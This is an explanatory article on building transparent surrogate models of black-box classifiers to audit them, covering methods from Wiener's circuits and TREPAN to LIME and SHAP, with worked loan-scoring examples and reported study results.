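# Transparent models as copies of black-box models: how they are built, tested and used to audit AI

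## What black boxes, white boxes and surrogate models are

A surrogate model is a simple stand-in for a model that people cannot study directly because its owner keeps it secret or it is too complicated to follow. An analyst collects the original model's outputs, fits a much simpler model to them, such as a short decision tree or a points score, and studies that instead. Computer scientists began doing this with neural networks around 1990. Journalists later did it with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate who will be arrested again.

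Researchers disagree about how far to rely on surrogate models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that where a decision could seriously harm someone, institutions should use a transparent model from the start instead of a black box. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, see explaining a black box from the outside as particularly important where a transparent model is infeasible, but they also warn that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

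### A loan score with three inputs

A lender, for example, records three *inputs* about each applicant: yearly income, debt as a percentage of that income, and the number of payments missed in the past two years. A *model* is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an *output*, here the estimated probability that the applicant will default, or fail to repay. The lender's *training data* are records of several thousand earlier loans, each with the three inputs and whether the borrower repaid. To produce the model, a program adjusted the numbers inside it, called *weights*, until its outputs fitted those records well.

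The lender's model could take many forms, and some of them fit on a postcard. A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

```
log-odds of default = -2 - 0.02 × income (in thousands)
                         + 0.03 × debt (in % of income)
                         + 0.8  × missed payments
```

The *log-odds* of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Risk models often add their terms on this scale because a sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. For an applicant with an income of 50,000, debts of 40% and one missed payment, the sum is −2 − 1 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1, which converts to a probability of about 27%.

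Real scores of this kind can be even simpler. Rudin gives one for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It has five items, each of which adds or subtracts one point. Each point adds one to the log-odds of arrest, and the risk is 26.9% at zero points, 50% at one and 73.1% at two.

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests:

```
Two or more missed payments?
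  yes: predict default
  no:  debt above 40% of income?  yes: predict default
                                  no:  predict repayment
```

A rule list is a ranked set of conditions, and the highest one that fits the applicant settles the matter:

```
IF three or more missed payments                THEN predict default
ELSE IF debt above 40% and income below 30,000  THEN predict default
ELSE predict repayment
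```

An *additive model* keeps the sum of the linear score but allows each input a curve instead of a straight line:

```
log-odds of default = -1.5 + f(income) + g(debt) + h(missed payments)
```

The curve g might be zero up to a debt of 30%, rise to +1.5 at 60% and stay level after that. A reader can see what each input contributes from the three curves. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs, for instance to make debt count for more when income is low. Explainable boosting machines are a widely used model of this kind.

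All four are *transparent models*, also called white-box, glass-box or interpretable models, because a person can read and follow the whole calculation. But having one of these forms does not guarantee that a model is transparent. Under the strictest test, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets out, a person must be able to take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. A tree with three thousand branches fails this test. Lipton concludes that long rule lists, deep trees and linear models with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

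A looser standard requires only that each part of the model make sense by itself. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods. It classes decision trees as models a person can work through whole, and linear and additive models as ones a person can understand piece by piece. Meeting the looser standard depends as much on the inputs as on the arithmetic. If the lender's third input were "bureau index 7" instead of missed payments, the formula would be just as short but would tell an applicant very little.

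### Two reasons to call a box black, two reasons to call it white

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. The lender's linear score is only three lines long, but it is a black box to every applicant if the lender keeps it as a trade secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS is also a black box because it is proprietary. It uses more than 130 factors, but based on its documentation, she thinks it would count as an interpretable model if the company published it.

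Outsiders at least know which inputs a complicated public model uses, but they may not even be able to submit a test case to a secret one. Rudin adds that outsiders can easily reconstruct a secret model that has only a few terms, so a company that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to make it more complicated than it needs to be.

"White box" is ambiguous in the same way. AI auditors usually use it to describe access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, the intermediate values it computes and the ability to train it further. People who build readable models use "white box" to mean a model that a human can understand. Vidal and Ferry connect the two uses by noting that understanding a model directly typically assumes white-box access, but they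 reserve "transparency" for models whose structure and predictions humans can follow.

Suppose the lender replaces its linear score with a neural network of several billion weights and publishes all of them. Anyone can then download the model and inspect every multiplication in it, but nobody can tell from reading it why the lender turned down a particular applicant. The network is a white box in the sense that its inside is visible, and a black box in the sense that its inside is too complex to follow. The same is true of large language models with published weights. *White-box access*, which means seeing the weights or the code, is therefore different from *transparency*, which means being able to make sense of them.

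### Copying the score

The *target model* is the model that an analyst wants to copy, explain or audit. To make a surrogate of the lender's network, the analyst records the network's output for each applicant in a batch, then trains a small decision tree to predict those outputs. The only difference from ordinary training is that the tree learns from the network's predictions instead of from what the borrowers did.

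A *global surrogate* is meant to hold for every applicant, while a *local surrogate* is meant to hold only near one of them. For a single refused applicant, the analyst might vary the three inputs slightly, record how the network's output changes, and fit a linear score to the results. This often produces an *attribution*, a number for how much one part of the input moved the output. Attributions need a point of comparison. In the linear score with the weights given earlier, a debt of 40% adds 1.2 to the log-odds compared with an applicant who has no debt, but only 0.3 compared with one whose debt is 30%.

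A surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches its target, is measured separately from its accuracy, or how closely it matches the world. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, defines accuracy as the percentage of test cases that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the extracted tree agrees with its network.

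Suppose the lender runs its network on ten past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, and an analyst has fitted the small tree that tests missed payments and then debt.

| Borrower | Income (thousands) | Debt (% of income) | Missed payments | Target model predicts | Surrogate predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 15 | 0 | repay | repay | repaid |
| B | 28 | 45 | 0 | default | default | repaid |
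| C | 45 | 20 | 1 | repay | repay | defaulted |
| D | 33 | 30 | 3 | default | default | defaulted |
| E | 90 | 50 | 0 | repay | default | repaid |
| F | 51 | 25 | 0 | repay | repay | repaid |
| G | 24 | 10 | 2 | default | default | repaid |
| H | 38 | 55 | 1 | default | default | defaulted |
| I | 70 | 35 | 0 | repay | repay | repaid |
| J | 41 | 38 | 1 | repay | repay | defaulted |

The two models agree on nine borrowers out of ten, so the surrogate's fidelity is 90%. The target model predicts only six of the ten outcomes correctly, and the surrogate predicts five. On B, C, G and J they agree with each other and are both wrong, so high fidelity is not evidence that the target model is accurate. The analyst also should not want the surrogate to correct the target's mistakes, because a tree that correctly predicted repayment for G would be a worse copy of the target, even though it would be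 more accurate.

The tree disagrees with the black box only on E, a high earner with heavy debts. The tree has no test on income, so it treats E like anyone else who owes half a year's pay. If all ten borrowers had resembled E, the same tree might have had a fidelity close to zero, so a fidelity figure means little without a description of the cases used to measure it.

### What the auditor can get at

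The quality of an outsider's surrogate depends heavily on how much access the target model's owner allows. The least an auditor can work with is *recorded-score access*, which means having a file of past applicants and their scores but no way to get scores for new applicants. If nearly everyone in the file with a low income also has high debts, the auditor will struggle to tell which of the two affects the score. If the file contains no high earners with three missed payments, the surrogate's output for such a person is a guess.

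With *query access*, the auditor can submit any applicant, including invented ones, and see the output. By comparing two applicants who differ only in income, the auditor can tell whether that difference changes the output for them, whatever the pattern in past cases. Casper and colleagues call this black-box access and rank it as the lowest level in their scheme. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also describes it as the weakest form of access to a trained model, and argues that audits should require at least this much because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. A file of recorded scores doesn't meet that minimum, but it may be all that an outsider can get for a secret model.

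*White-box access* lets the auditor see the weights or the code. Published definitions differ on what else it covers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the source code and the training procedure, while Casper and colleagues put source code, training data and documentation into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. They also recognise intermediate levels of access, as when an auditor can see the probabilities from which a language model samples its output but not its weights. The value of white-box access depends on the model. If the lender's model is the three-line linear score, the auditor can read it directly and no longer needs a surrogate. If it is the network with billions of weights, the auditor can see all of them and may still want a readable copy.

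### From electrical circuits to neural networks

The idea of imitating a black box with a white one is older than machine learning. It appears in the preface that the mathematician Norbert Wiener added to the 1961 second edition of his *Cybernetics* (1948). His black box is an electrical device that performs a definite operation on its input voltage, though the engineer may know nothing about how it is built. His white box is a similar circuit that the engineer has built to a definite plan, to produce a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener remarks in a footnote that both terms are "of not very well determined usage", and their usage is still unsettled.

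His procedure for copying the black box is a recognisable ancestor of the surrogate. The engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a set of white boxes. Write y for the output of the black box and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on for the outputs of the white boxes. The aim is to find coefficients that make a weighted sum of white boxes match the black one:

```
y ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + ...      where   cₖ = average of (y × wₖ)
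```

The rule for the coefficients works because Wiener picks white boxes for which, under this noise, the product of two different outputs averages zero and the product of an output with itself averages one. Multiplying y by wₖ and averaging therefore removes every term except the k-th. A multiplying device and a condenser can perform these operations in hardware, and suitable feedback can set the coefficients automatically. The assembled circuit then responds to inputs as the black box does. Wiener calls it an "operational equivalent" but notes that the two may be built quite differently inside.

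That qualification mattered little in engineering. Engineers in the field of *system identification* build mathematical models of machines and processes from measurements of their inputs and outputs. They often need a model only to predict or control the system, and a model with the wrong structure may do that well. They also learned to choose their test inputs carefully, since a poor choice leaves parts of the system's behaviour unmeasured. But an auditor who asks whether a loan score uses income wants to know about the inside of the box, and Claude Shannon had already shown that indefinitely many different circuits can produce the same outward behaviour.

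The problem entered computer science with neural networks, which by the early 1990s were outperforming decision trees on many tasks, although users could not tell what the networks had learned. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed a growing set of methods for turning a trained network into rules. They warned that such networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described one such method for producing if-then rules.

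Many early techniques required a particular kind of network or a special training method, and others relied on simplifying assumptions about the network's individual units. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, has none of these requirements. It queries the network and grows a decision tree using only the network's outputs, without examining its internal structure. Craven therefore presents it in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), as a method for a trained network "or any other learned model".

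## Fitting a readable model to a whole black box

TREPAN takes a trained network and its training data, and returns a decision tree. Like any surrogate, the tree learns from the network's predictions instead of the true outcomes. TREPAN needs only query access, and uses the network as an *oracle* to classify both real and invented cases. The rest resembles ordinary tree building, in which a program puts all the cases in one group, finds the test that best separates the classes, and repeats this on each resulting group.

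### TREPAN step by step

A group that the tree has not yet split is a *leaf*, and every case in it gets the same prediction. Most tree-building programs of the 1990s followed one branch to its end before starting another. Craven and Shavlik instead gave each leaf n a score and had TREPAN split the highest-scoring leaf first:

```
f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))
```

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that end up in the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree matches the network. The product is the share of all cases that end up in that leaf and on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose one leaf receives 40% of loan applicants and matches the lender's network on 90% of them, while another receives 10% and matches on half. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf first. If the tree is limited to ten tests, TREPAN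 therefore places them where they can add the most fidelity.

To choose a test for a leaf, TREPAN generates cases that would reach it. If the leaf lies below "two or more missed payments" and "debt above 40%", the algorithm draws a random value for each input from the range seen in the training data, within those two constraints. It might produce an applicant with three missed payments, a debt of 52% and an income of 31,000, whom the network then classifies. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 real and generated cases before every split. Because TREPAN draws each input separately, some generated applicants will combine values that never occur together in real borrowers, and the tree may use some of its tests to describe how the network classifies these unrealistic applicants.

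The tests can have the form *m-of-n*, which holds when at least m of n listed conditions are true, such as "at least two of: income below 30,000, debt above 40%, any missed payment". A tree with one condition per test would need several branches to express this. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

The algorithm stops splitting a leaf when nearly all the cases that reach it belong to one class. In the experiments, it queried the network until the answers showed, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the leaf's cases shared a class. A separate limit of 15 tests kept the tree small.

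Craven and Shavlik tried this on four data sets: heart disease in 303 patients, the voting records of 435 members of Congress, 468 stretches of DNA that might be promoters (sites where a cell begins reading a gene), and 20,000 stretches that might code for proteins. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard tree-building program, on the true outcomes.

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree | Tests in C4.5 tree |
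|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The copied trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned from the data, although on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. On protein coding, the gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point, but TREPAN's tree used 10 tests and C4.5's used 155. These counts slightly overstate how much simpler TREPAN's tree is, since one m-of-n test can list several conditions. TREPAN's tree had 36 conditions and C4.5's had 155.

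A tree copied from a network could predict heart disease better than a tree that learned from the patients themselves, because ordinary trees run out of data. With about 270 patients, four even splits leave around 17 in each branch, and C4.5 has to choose the next test using only those 17. TREPAN chooses it using 1,000 cases, including invented ones that the network labels. The invented cases contain no new facts about heart disease, because the network learned from the same 270 patients. But TREPAN can generate as many as it needs, and their labels reflect the network's generalisations from those patients, which were better than a tree's on these data sets.

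According to a survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2022), later researchers tried to fix limitations of the original TREPAN. It could only assign classes, not predict quantities, and its m-of-n tests became awkward with many inputs, so several successors went back to one condition per test. The survey also finds that ordinary trees aren't expressive enough to approximate modern deep networks. Trees need inputs that are meaningful individually, such as age or debt, so they are poorly suited to the pixels of a photograph.

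### Drawing cases inside each branch

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, kept querying the target for more cases but changed how the algorithm invents them. They compared their method with Breiman and Shang's (1996) *born-again trees*, which also learn from invented cases. The born-again method uses rejection sampling, which draws cases from the whole population and discards those that don't reach the branch in question. If a branch holds 2% of the population, 1,000 draws leave about 20 usable cases, so the data run out deep in the tree, as they do for C4.5.

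The 2017 algorithm first fits a mixture of overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the training data. One cluster might contain low earners with heavy debts and another high earners with light ones. This preserves some of the connection between income and debt, which is lost when TREPAN draws each input separately. Within each cluster the inputs vary independently, which makes it easy to sample under constraints. For a branch where debt exceeds 40%, the algorithm reweights each cluster by how much of it lies above 40% and picks a cluster according to those weights. It then draws each input from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the branch's limits so that every draw lands in the branch. Bastani and colleagues call this active sampling.

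The algorithm then looks for the input x and threshold t with the largest *gain*:

```
H(C)  = Pr(C) × (1 − Σ p_y²)
gain  = H(C) − H(C and x ≤ t) − H(C and x > t)
```

C is the set of conditions that lead to the leaf, Pr(C) is the share of all cases that meet them, and p_y is the share of those cases that the target assigns to class y. The part in brackets, the Gini impurity, is zero when the target assigns all of those cases to the same class and 0.5 when it divides them evenly between two.

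Suppose the algorithm generates 1,000 loan applicants and the lender's network predicts that 400 of them will default. Two candidate tests divide the applicants as follows.

| Test | Group | Applicants | Predicted to default | Impurity | Share × impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | everyone | 1,000 | 400 | 0.48 | 0.480 |
| Two or more missed payments | yes | 200 | 160 | 0.32 | 0.064 |
| | no | 800 | 240 | 0.42 | 0.336 |
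| Debt above 40% | yes | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| | no | 500 | 150 | 0.42 | 0.210 |

The gain from testing missed payments is 0.48 − 0.064 − 0.336 = 0.08, and the gain from testing debt is 0.48 − 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.02, so the algorithm adds the missed-payments test to the tree. The tree now predicts default for the 200 applicants with more than one missed payment and repayment for the other 800. It agrees with the network on 160 + 560 = 720 applicants, compared with 600 when it predicted repayment for everyone. To split the larger group again, the algorithm draws a fresh batch of applicants with at most one missed payment and repeats the calculation.

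On twelve further problems Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, another standard tree-building program, which they trained on the target's outputs for the real cases only. Their trees had the higher fidelity every time, though often by little. They measured fidelity for classifiers with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. For a forest trained on 97 prostate cancer patients, active sampling raised it from 0.818 to 0.900, but for a forest trained on dermatology cases it went from 0.967 to 0.970. (A *random forest* combines the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds, which makes it hard to read even though each tree in it has a readable form.)

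They also proved that, with enough samples, the extracted tree will almost certainly agree on almost all inputs with the *exact greedy tree*, which is the tree the same procedure would grow if it could query the target without limit. The theorem does not guarantee that either tree will agree with the target. Suppose the lender's network predicts default whenever an applicant's debt percentage exceeds their income in thousands. On a graph of debt against income, that rule is a diagonal line, which a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate with a staircase. If the analyst allows two tests, the staircase is very coarse, and a million more queries would help place the two tests but would not add steps. The exact greedy tree may not even be the best tree of its size, because the procedure picks each split without looking ahead. The theorem also covers only inputs from the fitted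 distribution, which may differ from the applicants the lender actually sees.

The theorem does support stability. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a forest that predicts diabetes, then counted how often two trees had the same test, with the same threshold, at the same position. With 20,000 samples per split, the average share of matching tests was 0.67, compared with 0.25 for born-again trees. With 2,000 samples, the figures were 0.52 and 0.22. Even with the better method and the larger sample, a third of the tests differed between trees, so an auditor who wants to report that a model "looks at cholesterol before age" should first extract the tree several times.

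The diabetes tree nevertheless led to a discovery. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it gave a lower risk to those with certain other diagnoses, including a fungal infection of the nails. A physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, but suggested that people with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor and might have had preventive advice. The researchers confirmed that the pattern existed in the data and in the forest. A ranking of the forest's inputs by overall influence would have missed it, since none of these diagnoses was in the top 40. However, the forest predicted real outcomes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so some of what the tree revealed may have been peculiar to a weak model.

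Two cases in a workshop paper of the same year, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), are closer to an audit. In the first, the researchers trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned as an input, which gives the answer away. This input appeared in all ten extracted trees and at the top of six. In the second, they looked for the effect of gender in forests that predict students' grades. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees. Changing it moved the forest's prediction by 0.49 points out of 20 on average in those seven cases, and still moved it by 0.25 points in the other three. A small tree has room only for the largest effects, so a missing input is weak evidence that the target ignores it.

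### Copying with curves instead of branches

Nothing in the method requires the surrogate to be a tree. Vidal and Ferry give a general recipe: choose a family of readable models, then pick the member of it that minimises

```
disagreement with the target + λ × complexity
```

where λ sets how much fidelity the analyst will give up for a simpler model. Researchers also call this *distillation*, and the family can just as well consist of additive models.

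The analyst usually records the target's log-odds instead of its verdicts, because a verdict of "default" doesn't show whether the probability was 51% or 99%. One common way to fit the curves is to start with a constant equal to the average log-odds and set every curve to zero. The program takes the first input, say income, and calculates the average of the target's log-odds minus the current sum of the constant and curves for each income band. It adds that average to the income curve at that band. It then does the same for debt and missed payments, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing.

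An additive surrogate goes wrong in a characteristic way when the target combines inputs. Suppose the lender's network adds 2 to the log-odds of applicants who have both a low income and a high debt, and nothing for anyone else, and that all four combinations of income and debt are equally common. The closest additive copy by squared error starts from −0.5, adds 1 for a low income and adds 1 for a high debt:

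| Applicant | Target | Additive copy |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 0 | −0.5 |
| High income, high debt | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low income, low debt | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low income, high debt | 2 | 1.5 |

Anyone reading the copy would conclude that the lender penalises low earners whatever they owe, when it does not penalise those with small debts. Adding a term for the pair of income and debt fixes this completely. But the number of pairs grows from three with three inputs to 4,950 with a hundred, and a reader cannot study that many terms.

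Another solution combines the two forms, using a short tree to sort cases into groups and a separate additive model for each group. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared a method of this kind, called SLIM, with eleven others on 67 public data sets. On the 28 where the random forest predicted a quantity, SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23. Even a single linear formula ranked among the three closest methods on 14. SLIM's trees are short, but they take longer to read than their size suggests because each leaf has its own list of coefficients.

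On the 39 data sets where the forest assigned classes, inTrees had the best average rank for closeness to the forest. It collects rules from the trees inside the forest, so it requires white-box access. Two kinds of single tree fitted only to the forest's outputs came next. The software that Mairhöfer and colleagues used had no version of SLIM for classes. They mostly left each method at its default or recommended settings, so the rankings could change with tuning. No method was best at everything; for example, the one that most reliably gave the shortest models was not generally the closest to the forest.

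### Guarantees and exact copies

All these methods produce a copy first and measure its fidelity afterwards. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee about fidelity to the target itself. They used *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which bounds the chance that a tree matching the target on a random sample is still a bad copy.

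The reasoning works by elimination. Call a tree bad if it disagrees with the target on more than 20% of cases. The chance that a particular bad tree matches the target on 124 random cases is less than 0.8 to the power 124, or about one in a trillion. Ozaki and colleagues take the number of possible trees with three tests and 22 yes-or-no inputs to be 3²², about 31 billion. The chance that any bad tree among them survives is therefore at most about 3%, comfortably below the 10% that they were willing to accept. Since real copies are rarely perfect, they also derived a sample size m for trees that make up to k mistakes on the sample:

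```
m ≥ (1/ε) × [ ln( N × (k+1) × ε^(1−k) / δ ) + k ] + k
```

N is the number of possible trees, ε the share of disagreement the analyst will tolerate, and δ the accepted chance of failure. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and ten mistakes allowed, a three-test tree needs 277 cases.

They applied this to four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a missing word. The test sentences followed a template that gave a person's period and place of birth and one of eight occupations, such as nurse, boxer or singer, and the model had to fill in "he" or "she". Occupation mattered most in the extracted trees. The most frequent rule was that a nurse is "she", and other rules gave "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers.

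The guarantee assumes that the target behaves exactly like one of the trees under consideration, which ensures that some tree will make few enough mistakes. There is no reason to expect a language model to behave like a three-test tree. The analyst can see when the assumption fails in practice, because every small tree then makes more than k mistakes on the sample and the bound doesn't cover any of them. In this experiment, trees with no mistakes needed 18 tests. The case study also hardly needs a guarantee, because its template yields only 360 sentences and an auditor could submit all of them. The method would be more useful where there are too many possible inputs to list.

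Some recent methods copy random forests perfectly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack called TRA that copies a forest with a fidelity of 1.0, both on cases spread evenly over all possible inputs and on ordinary test cases, and uses fewer queries than rival attacks. It exploits *counterfactuals*, the smallest changes to a case that would alter the output, which a company might offer as explanations to people it turns down. One counterfactual can reveal as much as many ordinary queries. If an applicant with a debt of 45% learns that 40% would have been enough, an attacker knows that the model has a threshold at 40%. Forests are especially vulnerable because their predictions change only at a finite number of such thresholds. A neural network's boundary can be diagonal or curved, in which case no tree that tests one input at a time can match it everywhere.

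A perfect copy may still be unreadable. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2020 method, which shares the name "born-again trees" with another method, that turns a forest into the smallest tree that makes the same prediction for every possible input. It needs access to the forest's internal structure, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Even the smallest tree can be large, because it has to make every distinction the forest makes, and there may be thousands.

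### What readers do with a transparent model

Bastani and colleagues tested whether people could use their trees by asking 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about the diabetes model, such as which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. Each student used both a 31-node tree and a rule list. The students answered more accurately with the tree, even though it was much larger. For one question about the list, they had to see that only the first three lines applied to patients on arthritis medication, and 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree. A rule list is less simple than it looks because a reader has to keep all the earlier lines in mind.

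These students had technical training and only had to read the model correctly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied how ordinary people make decisions with a transparent model. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. The formula had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. For each version, half the participants saw the coefficients and half saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

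In the first experiment, participants who could see the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, which is the ability Lipton's strict test of transparency requires. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although most would have done better by accepting it.

More troublingly, participants who could see the coefficients corrected a pricing error less than those who saw a black box, even though the coefficients showed its cause. The formula added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result.

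Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was the cause, since people busy with the coefficients may not notice that the apartment is strange. Two further experiments support this. When participants had to give their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

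The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee of a few dollars to price apartments, and an auditor who spends weeks on a single model may well do better. The formulas in the experiments were also the actual models rather than copies, so faithfulness was not an issue. But the results for the eight-input formula are a warning to anyone who builds surrogates. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none. Many surrogates have more than eight parts, including the 31-node tree that Bastani's students read.

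## Fitting a readable model around a single decision

Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know about that decision, not the lender's whole model. A local surrogate can be much simpler than a global one because even a complicated curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. The best-known local method, LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), needs only query access to the black-box model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*

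### How LIME works

Suppose a classifier sorts messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain its output for one message, LIME goes through four steps:

1. Make thousands of variants of the message by deleting random words.
2. Query the classifier for the probability of "atheism" for each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the original.
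4. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of words to the weighted results.

The coefficient of each word in the formula is its attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

```
L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where  L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²
       πₓ(z)       = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

Here x is the original message, f is the target model, z is a variant, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the variant keeps. D measures the distance between the variant and the original, and the *kernel width* σ sets how quickly the weight πₓ falls as that distance grows. L is the surrogate's weighted squared error. Ω penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas with up to K words and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with lasso, a form of regression that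 shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

The classifier in this example was real, and it labeled 94% of test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57% on web pages about the two subjects.

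LIME also works on photographs, where it greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After LIME highlighted the patches that mattered, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) extended the approach to generative models by varying the words of a prompt and measuring how much the resulting text or image changed.

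Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME against a known answer by training readable classifiers that used at most ten words for any one product review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is encouraging, but the classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees with few inputs, which are much easier to approximate than a large network.

### What counts as near

The fitted line depends on which inputs the analyst tries. Suppose the target model has one input, f(x) = x². An analyst who tries the inputs 0, 1 and 2 gets the outputs 0, 1 and 4, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 2. An analyst who tries −1, 0 and 1 gets the outputs 1, 0 and 1, and the best-fitting line is flat. The first analyst would conclude that x matters a great deal and the second that it doesn't matter at all, even though both fitted their lines correctly.

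The general rule comes from writing each input as c + u, where c is the centre of the neighbourhood and u is the distance from it:

```
(c + u)² = c² + 2cu + u²
```

If the inputs are spread evenly around c, the u² term is the same on both sides and doesn't tilt the line, so the slope is 2c. Someone who wants an explanation for x = 0.5 could reasonably use either of the two neighbourhoods above, since both include 0 and 1.

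The width of the neighbourhood can matter as well as its centre. For f(x) = x³ and inputs spread uniformly around zero, the fitted line has a slope of 0.6 if the inputs extend one unit each way and 0.006 if they extend a tenth of a unit. LIME's default kernel width is three quarters of the square root of the number of inputs. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider this too wide to be truly local.

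### Shapley values as a weighted fit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the weights from game theory rather than from nearness. A *Shapley value* is a player's share of a team's earnings, calculated by averaging what the player adds on joining over every order in which the players could have joined. The paper's method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

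Suppose an applicant has a low income, high debts and one missed payment. The lender's network starts from log-odds of −2, adds 2 if low income and high debt occur together, and adds 1 for the missed payment. The analyst hides some of the applicant's inputs by replacing them with those of a typical borrower, who has a high income, low debts and no missed payments:

| Inputs taken from the applicant | Log-odds of default |
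|---|---|
| None | −2 |
| Income | −2 |
| Debt | −2 |
| Missed payment | −1 |
| Income and debt | 0 |
| Income and missed payment | −1 |
| Debt and missed payment | −1 |
| All three | 1 |

If the analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, whichever of income and debt comes second raises the log-odds by 2. Each comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1. The missed payment always adds 1. The three values add up to 3, the difference between the applicant's output and the typical borrower's.

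Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit gives the same numbers. Their version, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's squared error, drops the complexity penalty and uses the weights

```
π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]
```

where M is the number of inputs, s is the number taken from the applicant, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs out of M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the formula to be exact for the typical borrower and for the applicant. With three inputs, the other six rows of the table all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit gives each input a coefficient of 1.

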